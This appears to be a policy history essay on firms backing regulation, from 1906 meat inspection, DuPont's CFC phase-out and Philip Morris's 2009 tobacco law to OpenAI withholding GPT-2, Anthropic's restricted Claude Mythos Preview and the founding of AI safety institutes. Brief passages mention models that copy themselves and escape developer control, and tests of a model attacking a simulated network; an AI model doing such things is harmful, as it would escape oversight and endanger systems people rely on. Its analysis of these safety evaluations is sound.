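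Newman reports that the number of packers trading between states fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. If the department decided that a firm was too small to justify an inspector, the firm had to stop selling across state lines. The sanitary rules also required more rebuilding in small, old plants than in modern Chicago plants. Over the same four years, Armour's profits rose from 6 percent to over 9 percent of its net worth.

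The explanation is plausible, but these figures don't measure the size of the Act's effect. A packer that gave up interstate trade could still sell within its own state, so the 623 missing firms did not necessarily close. Refrigerated beef had already been displacing local slaughterhouses for decades. The year 1906 is also a misleading starting point for Armour's profits, because *The Jungle* had depressed sales that year.

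Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, concludes that both Acts favoured the large packers at the public's expense. But he rejects the historian Gabriel Kolko's claim that the packers lobbied for a government-enforced cartel, and thinks they were mostly defending themselves against bills proposed by others. His argument that the Acts harmed the public depends on the view that cooking made most diseased meat safe and that better refrigeration would have reduced the danger anyway. He concedes that federal regulation improved the quality of meat.

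Other historians give more weight to health. Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”*, trace the regulation of cattle tuberculosis to genuine health concerns, and describe a dealer who exposed thousands of dairy herds and families to the disease. Law and Libecap (2004), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, found that the public interest, industry capture, and pressure from officials and the press all contributed to the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which Congress also passed in 1906. The same mix of causes seems likely for meat regulation.

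Outsiders could check the accusations against the packers by visiting the plants. Staff from the Department of Agriculture did so and concluded that Sinclair had misrepresented several facts; for example, they found no poisoned rats in the food. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two other investigators, who reported rotten wooden tables and workers spitting on floors where meat lay.

### DuPont and the ozone layer, 1986 to 1988

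Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but opposed regulation in the meantime.

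DuPont changed its position twice. In September 1986 it said it still saw no immediate danger from current CFC emissions, but it considered worldwide limits prudent and supported an international protocol. It estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume within about five years if companies had an incentive to develop them, which neither the market nor regulators had provided. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

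The second change came in March 1988. In a letter early that month, quoted in the campaign document *Du Pont*, DuPont's chairman still wrote that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. An international scientific panel then reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Historians disagree about how far profit explains DuPont's support for restricting CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) treats profit as essential, together with the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and the threat of stricter American rules. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them. But customers wouldn't pay such prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont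 needed governments to create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe call its alliance with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy", which is close to Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists. A DuPont manager later said in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that companies in this industry make their money at the beginning and end of a product's life.

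Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, thinks the popular version of this story gets the order of events wrong. In a reply to Grist (2011), he wrote that DuPont had abandoned its research on substitutes around 1980 and had not proved one in any major use when governments signed the treaty. The company had cautiously accepted something like a freeze on emissions, but when negotiators moved towards a 50 percent cut, it protested loudly and kept protesting until early 1988. The important technical advances came after the treaty, and companies made them because they expected restrictions. Parson traces the rumour of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article whose researchers had interviewed executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor.

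The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can expect to develop a product before its rivals even if it has made little progress so far. Maxwell co-wrote a 1993 article on the British response in the same journal, but he and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited and mention the rumoured breakthrough only as something that European producers feared.

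Patents don't settle the question either. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute, in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives immediately before and after the signing. But a patented process may be far too expensive to use. The total of more than 20 also supports neither side, because it combines applications from before the signing, which would support Maxwell and Briscoe's case, with later ones, which would support Parson's.

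DuPont later told Congress that its 1988 phase-out decision was voluntary and based on the science. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that its managers knew the panel's findings would bring stricter rules, and that one of them wanted DuPont to announce first and get the credit. Profit seems to explain well why DuPont could accept limits in 1986. It explains the timing of the 1988 decision less well, because the prospect of selling substitutes had existed for years and the panel's report was new.

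The rules went much further than DuPont had asked. The company had wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, but in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995. Congress also taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs. Electronics companies, which had been among DuPont's most profitable customers, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Large producers still did better than small ones, especially those in developing countries, which could not make the new chemicals.

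The public benefit is clearer than DuPont's. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a report by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), says that ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The hole itself varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind around the pole. At its largest, the hole covered 10.5 million square miles, and a NASA scientist estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. This probably understates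 the treaty's effect, since chlorine levels would have kept rising without it. Researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

Outside scientists could measure ozone and CFCs themselves, so they didn't need to rely on DuPont to assess the danger. They relied on the company much more for information about the cost and timing of substitutes. Parson recalls that in 1979 DuPont said substitutes were possible but expensive and ten years away, and most of its audience took this to mean that developing them would be very hard and might fail. When DuPont repeated this at a government workshop in mid-1986, officials and environmentalists persuaded people that it meant substitutes were feasible.

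### Philip Morris and the Tobacco Control Act of 2009

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not regulate cigarettes unless Congress gave it the power. Philip Morris, which made Marlboro and sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, then broke with most of its industry and supported a law granting that power. It no longer denied that smoking causes disease, but it wanted adults to remain free to smoke. Internal documents that lawsuits had forced the company to release link its support for the law to its hopes of repairing its reputation and improving its position in court. The company also negotiated over the bill directly with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an anti-smoking group.

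The law that Congress passed in June 2009 gave Philip Morris the main things it wanted. The FDA gained power over the content and marketing of cigarettes, but it may not ban them outright or reduce their nicotine to zero. Manufacturers need its permission to sell new products or to claim that a product is less harmful than others. They fund the FDA's work in proportion to their market share, so Philip Morris pays the most. This funding arrangement is the reverse of what the meat packers obtained, and a firm that only wanted to shift costs onto its rivals is unlikely to have chosen it.

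Philip Morris's competitors, such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They argued that it restricted advertising and new products, which smaller brands need to win smokers away from the leader. Several sued over the marketing rules in 2009, but Philip Morris did not. Congress also banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, the one flavour with large American sales. Indonesia, which exported clove cigarettes, complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2012.

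Philip Morris did not gain the monopoly its rivals had predicted under the 2009 tobacco law. Its share of the American cigarette market slipped from about 50 percent in 2009 to about 46 percent in 2024. Marlboro's share, which had grown during the 2000s, stayed slightly above 40 percent. That is consistent with the rivals' milder claim that the law would preserve existing market shares, although a mature brand in a shrinking market might have kept its share anyway. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, which left two companies with about four fifths of sales. The barrier to entry is easier to see in e-cigarettes, which the FDA brought under the same law in 2016. By mid-2025 it had authorised only a few dozen of these products, most of them owned by large tobacco companies. Many small firms failed to get permission, while shops went on selling unauthorised imports.

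The share of American adults who smoke fell from 24.7 percent in 1997 to 20.6 percent in 2009 and 11.5 percent in 2021, so the decline was more than twice as fast after 2009. Other changes besides the law also contributed. The federal cigarette tax rose from 39 cents to about $1.01 a pack two months before Congress passed the law, e-cigarettes spread in the following decade, and many states raised their own taxes. Philip Morris kept its profits up by charging more for fewer cigarettes, which shows that a company can do well while the harm from its product declines.

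### How far AI resembles these cases

In all three cases, the companies had less influence over whether there would be a rule than over who paid for it, which firms and products it covered, and how fast it took effect. This suggests that the detailed clauses of an AI bill deserve close reading. The cases also suggest that reputation can matter to companies as much as competition. The packers wanted a government inspection stamp, and Philip Morris wanted to look responsible. A frontier developer could want a government test of its models for the same reason, and the test would help it even if no competitor left the market.

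AI companies often warn about their own products. In the earlier cases, a novelist raised the alarm about meat, two chemists about CFCs and generations of doctors about cigarettes, and the companies conceded the problem late or only in part. A warning that a model is dangerously capable can also advertise it, whereas warnings about trichinosis did not help sell pork. DuPont could move its customers to different chemicals, but AI developers have no obvious safer substitute to sell. People remember these three cases because each ended in a rule, so we can't use them to estimate how often a company that asks for regulation gets it.

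The most important difference from advanced AI is that the harms of these products were measurable when the rules were written. Inspectors could see the worms in pork under a microscope. By 2009 health officials attributed more than 400,000 American deaths a year to smoking.

The CFC case is the closest parallel to AI, because when governments signed the treaty in 1987, scientists had measured the ozone hole but not yet established its cause, and negotiators relied partly on computer forecasts. But scientists soon used aircraft to detect a chlorine compound in the hole that linked it to CFCs, and governments tightened the treaty within three years. No instrument can measure the risk of human extinction from AI. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a computer network, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe from that result takes a long chain of judgements. If governments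 regulate AI and no catastrophe follows, some people will credit the rules and others will conclude that there was never any danger, with no equivalent of the ozone measurements to settle the argument.

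## Models withheld as dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

A company that withholds an AI model because it is dangerous also signals that the model is powerful. A program that writes convincing fake news must write well, and one that can break into computers must be good at understanding software. Toby Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, explains why other researchers tend to hear such a warning as a boast. Creating a powerful new ability often both earns a laboratory scientific credit and creates a risk, so the laboratory can hardly warn of the risk without seeming to ask for the credit.

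Withholding the model strengthens this effect. Journalists write about a product that most people can't get, and the few customers who do get it have something their competitors lack. The company decides who those customers are and what they may do with the model. Most outsiders can't test it, so they have to take the company's word for how dangerous it is. All of this can benefit the company even if the danger is real.

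Withholding a model as dangerous can also backfire. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) considers it a problem that Anthropic's chief executive keeps talking about AI's safety problem, and uses airlines as a cautionary example. A bank might want a model that finds flaws in its software but hesitate to buy one from a company that talks about catastrophe. The company also gives up sales while it withholds the model.

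### GPT-2: what OpenAI withheld

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released a much smaller version, a technical paper and code for generating text, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

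The GPT-2 announcement was more modest than its reputation suggests. It does not contain the phrase "too dangerous", which ProMarket later attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It reported that a good sample usually took a few tries, that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI also expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to gain time for a discussion about when to publish such work. It asked governments only to monitor the spread and capabilities of AI more systematically.

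A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that staff withheld GPT-2 because of possible misuse and also as "a symbolic thing". Colleagues had worried about samples of fake news, and some people had advised against releasing the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Staff also believed that publication habits would take years to change, and wanted to start changing them while the stakes were low. In January 2019, Google researchers described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related model. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the usual way, and wanted to frame the subject before Google did.

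The staff interviews are unusually good evidence of an institutional agenda behind a warning, because they come from insiders, and they are also evidence of fear. They took place a year or more after the event, when the staff had reason to present the decision as far-sighted. But if the staff had been inventing a flattering story, they would probably have left out the wish to get ahead of Google.

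### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release". It would publish increasingly large versions of GPT-2, studying the effects of each before deciding on the next. The February version had about 8 percent as many parameters as the full model, the May version had 23 percent, and the August version had half. The full model followed in November. OpenAI also shared the larger versions early with selected research partners, and recommended both practices to other laboratories in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

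The plan could only work if nobody else published an equivalent model first. Shevlane puts the computing cost of reproducing GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000, which many research groups could afford. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced it. Some cooperated. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release a large model. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to generate fake news, and at first published only the smaller versions. But its lead author disagreed with OpenAI about who should have the largest version. He thought researchers needed it to develop defences, so he sent it to those who emailed him, after looking up their names online. The team published the largest version in September, two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

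Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced in June that he had replicated the full GPT-2 model and would publish it. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth", and that reproducing something scary was much cooler than reproducing something ordinary. So the secrecy meant to slow the model's spread gave at least one person a reason to copy it. Leahy decided not to publish his model after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

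Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious user could first download a model similar to the full GPT-2 four to seven months after OpenAI's announcement. The effect was real but short, and it depended on people whom OpenAI could only persuade.

### Did the feared misuse happen?

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model in November. That finding covers nine months in which the public mostly had the smaller versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. It therefore doesn't show that the warning was a false alarm, although critics such as Madhavi Singh in ProMarket have since used GPT-2 as an example of crying wolf.

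Misuse would also have been hard to detect. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 percent of the texts that the full model wrote. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human-written articles, then in a set of 1,000 articles, 10 of them machine-written, it would catch nine or ten of the machine-written ones and wrongly flag about 50 of the others. OpenAI thought that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 percent or more. Without one, nobody could count the fake articles in circulation, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how many there were.

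Tests of the model's abilities were more informative. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles, and in one group 72 percent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But readers in a Cornell survey gave the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The evidence supports OpenAI's claim about what GPT-2 could do, but does not show whether anyone did much harm with it.

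*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, as saying that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harm. He considered this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Clark still stood by the request that governments monitor AI systematically.

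### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to get attention. According to KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), the theory was that news outlets would cover the research more if they could present it as dangerous, and that the coverage would raise OpenAI's profile and the perceived value of its safety work. As support, the article noted that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had emailed selected journalists who agreed not to publish before a set time, which led to a burst of stories on the same day about an AI too dangerous to release. It also called this a normal way to announce research. The emails show that OpenAI wanted coverage, but not that it withheld the model to get it.

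The effect of withholding GPT-2 on attention is easier to establish than OpenAI's motive. The decision drew more attention than the model's performance did, according to a review at the end of the year by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Machine-learning researchers largely disliked the decision, because it looked like hype and made the work harder to verify. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, called it counterproductive. Experts in AI policy, who would later advise governments, mostly welcomed it, even though they did not consider this model especially risky.

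No firm norm emerged in 2019, as CSET notes, though the discussion continued under the Partnership on AI, an industry and research association. The term "staged release" survived with a looser meaning. *Staged release*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it for any release that starts narrowly so that the developer can find and fix problems. According to the post, this probably doesn't help much when each new model is only slightly better than the last, but is likely to matter more once a small improvement could enable catastrophic misuse. GPT-2 was released in stages by model size until every size was public, whereas the next prominent case was staged by customer group.

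### Claude Mythos Preview: who got access

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement with four others, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company said that over a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including a 27-year-old flaw and some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other AI developers to have similar models before long, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

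Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and would share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

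Members gained time to repair their products before attackers had comparable tools. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also gained a product, since participants could use the model through their cloud services. Anthropic gained working relationships with some of the world's largest software buyers and a reason to discuss the model with American officials. It invited other AI companies to help set industry standards, though it suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work.

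It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up in return. The credits are worth $100 million at Anthropic's own prices, so they probably cost it less. The larger sacrifice was the income from a general release. That could make the decision a costly signal of sincerity, but the amount of lost income is unknown, and if Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, it would have had to ration the model anyway.

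### The antitrust objection

Singh argues in ProMarket that the project risks breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade, in two ways. The first is through the exchange of information. The Department of Justice holds that competitors can break the law by sharing information even if they never fix a price, and the partners share technical data and best practices that outside firms don't see. The second is through a collective refusal to deal, in which a group of firms denies something important to their competitors. For example, Google can secure its browser with Mythos and CrowdStrike also has the model, but makers of competing browsers and smaller security firms don't have access. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also missing from the list of partners, and Singh finds the selection criteria unclear.

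Her argument about the head start is the more convincing of the two. Its legal weakness is that Anthropic seems to have chosen the participants itself, and American law generally lets a single company choose its customers. To find a collective refusal, a court would need evidence that the partners agreed to keep others out. Some of the benefits reach outsiders, because a repair to Linux or another open-source program protects everyone who uses it. Such repairs don't help the maker of a competing browser whose code nobody has searched with Mythos.

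Singh suggests a Department of Justice review rather than an end to the project. Companies can ask the department for a business review letter, which states whether it would currently challenge a planned collaboration. In such a review, the department could limit how long the exclusive access lasts, confine the exchange to security matters, and check that partners don't use the model to improve their commercial products. It could also examine whether the danger justifies the restriction. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment.

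Even if Singh is right about the harm, it isn't regulatory capture, because Anthropic, not a regulator, wrote the access rules. A public agency would have had to give reasons for admitting CrowdStrike and excluding its smaller competitors, and those competitors could have challenged those reasons.

### Fear as marketing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". According to AIChief, he compared it on a podcast to telling people you are about to drop a bomb on them and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that such fear serves people who want to keep AI in the hands of a few. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since $100 million was the value of the credits Anthropic gave away. Altman also runs Anthropic's main competitor, and OpenAI had faced the same accusation over GPT-2. He may still be right about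 how the announcement worked as publicity.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of fear-mongering to achieve regulatory capture, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He and Altman both claim that Anthropic profits from fear, but Altman says it does so by getting customers to pay for protection, while Sacks says it does so by getting legislators to pass rules that hurt start-ups. Project Glasswing fits Altman's account better because it offered a product and didn't ask for a law.

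The weak form of the charge is that Anthropic's warning helped to sell Claude Mythos Preview. That is almost certainly true, and it would be true of any accurate warning about a useful product. The strong form is that the model couldn't do what Anthropic said it could, which outsiders can test.

### What outside tests found

Anthropic published a great deal about the model, including a 244-page model card describing its abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first model card Anthropic had published for a model it did not sell to the public. But the company was describing its own product. Others could check some of the claims in the announcement. Anthropic described several flaws that the makers of the software had already repaired, and those makers could confirm or deny that the flaws had been real. For many of the rest, it published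 cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text existed in April. A hash doesn't show that a flaw is serious, or that there are thousands of them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own experiment in which Mythos Preview tried to attack a simulated computer network from start to finish. In April 2026 the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. These rates are rough because there were so few attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce an improvement this large nearly one time in five. The experiment is much better evidence that the model can sometimes complete the whole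 attack than of how often it succeeds or whether the newer version is better. A simulation also differs from a real network whose staff are watching for intruders.

METR, a non-profit research group, measures how long a task a model can handle. Its "time horizon" is the time that a skilled person would need for tasks which the model completes half the time. For an early version of Mythos Preview METR reported at least 16 hours, and it considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, judged that Mythos was near the existing trend and no dramatic leap. METR's result is compatible with that. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from two months earlier, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and several estimates from 2026 have the horizon doubling roughly every four months. Two months of ordinary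 progress would therefore give

12 × 2^(2/4) ≈ 17 hours

The result fits a large jump equally well, because METR's tasks are too limited to measure one. And because METR tests general software work, a model could be on trend in those tests but above trend in computer security.

Marcus's view, if correct, counts against Anthropic's description of Mythos as a leap but not against its warning, because a model can become dangerous through ordinary progress. It would also mean that competitors were close behind, so the restriction could protect people only briefly. Anthropic had said much the same in its announcement.

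The tests make it hard to maintain that the warning was only marketing. If it had been empty, the model should have failed on the simulated network. But the result probably also increased the company's gain from the warning, because confirmation from a government is better publicity than anything Anthropic could have written. Outside testing does let people argue about the size of the danger without first deciding whether they trust Anthropic.

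Such testing depends on the developer's cooperation more than it did in 2019. Sceptics of OpenAI's claims could then reproduce GPT-2 for the price of a car. Training a frontier model costs far too much for sceptics to do the same, so the institute could test Mythos only because it had access. A company that wanted to exaggerate its model's dangers could refuse outside testers and give security as the reason.

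### Access after April 2026

Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, also restricted access to a model within months, and the American government took part. According to the newsletter post *Fables*, the administration decided to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer during its preview, which went beyond what a recent executive order required. *Fables* expresses surprise that many people concerned about AI safety reacted badly. One of them, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, called staggered deployment a "maximally terrible policy". Government approval answers part of Singh's objection, because a company no longer chooses alone who gets a head start. It also gives officials the power to favour some customers over others.

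Anthropic widened access on 6 October 2026 by expanding its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers. Security professionals apply to the program for models with fewer safety blocks. The tiers cover Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to the Preview. Anthropic moved existing Project Glasswing members into a tier called Specialized Access. A small security firm that Anthropic had left out in April could now apply, six months after its larger competitors gained access, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

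## The warnings of 2023 and the founding of the AI safety institutes

The government institute that tested Mythos Preview grew out of a taskforce that British ministers announced in March 2023. Over the next three months, two open statements and Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate warned that advanced AI could do enormous harm. By November, both Britain and the United States had safety institutes. The warnings could not have led to the creation of the British taskforce, which was announced before them, but they may have helped to change its purpose.

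### What the speakers asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and signed by researchers and executives, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures a week later, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

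Altman made the most specific request. When a senator asked him at a subcommittee hearing on 16 May what he would do, he proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He also wanted the agency to block models that could copy themselves and escape from their developers' control, according to SecurityWeek. The day before the hearing, he had attended a dinner with dozens of lawmakers, several of whom said he had impressed them, according to another article in Fortune (2023). On 22 May OpenAI also argued for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems and restrict their deployment, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts.

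The industry was divided over licensing. In the transcript of the US Senate hearing, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, IBM's Christina Montgomery says she doesn't think a new agency is necessary and that some AI tools might "potentially" need a licence. Gary Marcus, who testified as an academic, supported the agency. The senators were receptive because several of them regretted that Congress had failed to regulate social media, which gave them a reason to want rules whether or not they believed Altman's warning. Senator Chris Coons said Congress must not be as late again.

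The third warning, on 30 May, was a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but no leader of Meta. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.

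The same day, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in a headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The organisers were open about wanting to put the subject on the agenda. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the statement was meant to open up discussion. A forum post announcing it, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming extreme. The one-sentence statement requests no policy, but in the press release the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails and new institutions.

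### Why Britain set up a taskforce

The UK government announced the taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh, a policy paper on security and foreign affairs. Digital Policy Alert's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* dates the paper to 13 March, nine days before the date on the pause letter, so the letter cannot have caused the announcement. To justify it, ministers cited ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard as evidence of what large models could do. They told the taskforce to advance "UK sovereign capability", meaning models that Britain would not have to get from foreign companies.

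In December 2022 the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, drafted a memo titled *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*. It warned that American and Chinese firms led investment in language models and that Britain risked becoming dependent on them. The memo mentioned cyberattacks, disinformation and bias, but not human extinction, and it cited hostile states' use of the technology as a reason for Britain to have its own. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI Council*, a letter on the subject went to the science minister that month.

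One council member, BT's Adrian Joseph, told members of parliament in February 2023 that Britain was in an "AI arms race", Tech Monitor reported. The Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, had also been arguing for a sovereign capability for about a year. Rivalry between states is a well-documented cause of the taskforce, given the dates, the council's official role and the shared word "sovereign", which proves little alone.

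The UK government did not announce the money until 24 April, after the pause letter, but its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, gives little sign that the letter influenced the budget. Ministers justified the £100 million by economic growth and better public services. They planned to spend it on infrastructure for AI models and on public-service procurement, with the first pilots within six months. They also promised work on safety and reliability, mainly so that businesses and the public would trust the technology enough to adopt it.

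### The turn towards safety

The taskforce's purpose changed within eight weeks. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Inquirer, *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits from the*). Their joint statement listed risks from disinformation to "existential threats" and mentioned voluntary measures the companies were considering (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). The three executives agreed to work with the taskforce.

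The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published on 18 June, made safety research a key focus for the coming months, ahead of a global summit. By then, AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models for research. The April announcement mentioned neither the summit nor the access.

The choice of Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce is the best evidence that the warnings mattered. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in the Financial Times in April warning that a race to build "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. He then cited the extinction statement when he called on specialists to join the taskforce. After that statement, Sunak said publicly that the government was looking at the matter carefully. A legal commentator on Inforrm thought the claims about extinction seemed to have "jolted" Sunak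 into action, but this is an outsider's inference from the same events.

Other evidence limits how much credit the extinction statement deserves. Sunak's meeting took place six days before the statement came out, so existential threats were already on his agenda. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis had also briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed such a threat. Some of the people who warned the public also talked to the prime minister in private, and no document separates the effects of the public warnings from those of the private conversations.

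Britain also had a strategic reason to specialise in safety. £100 million was too little to compete for long with American developers, but it was a large sum in a field where governments had spent very little. The May statement described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion. The warnings probably helped to change the taskforce's purpose, but they did so by attaching a new problem to an existing body and budget. This fits Kingdon's observation that solutions often precede the problems they end up addressing.

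### Bletchley and the American institute

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and several companies agreed in principle to let governments test new models before release, though no law required them to.

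President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and two days later, in London, Vice-President Harris announced an American institute. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The timing suggests the administration wanted something to present at Sunak's summit, so the British initiative may have affected when the American institute appeared.

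The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* claims that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with funding from a large donor to AI safety work, "heavily shaped" the order. If so, the influence came through policy specialists who drafted text as well as through public statements. NIST would also have been an obvious home for the institute without any warning about extinction. Congress had told it to produce a framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. The evidence that public warnings led to the American institute is therefore weaker than the evidence that they redirected the British taskforce. The American effort had no similar change of purpose to show when the warnings could have taken effect.

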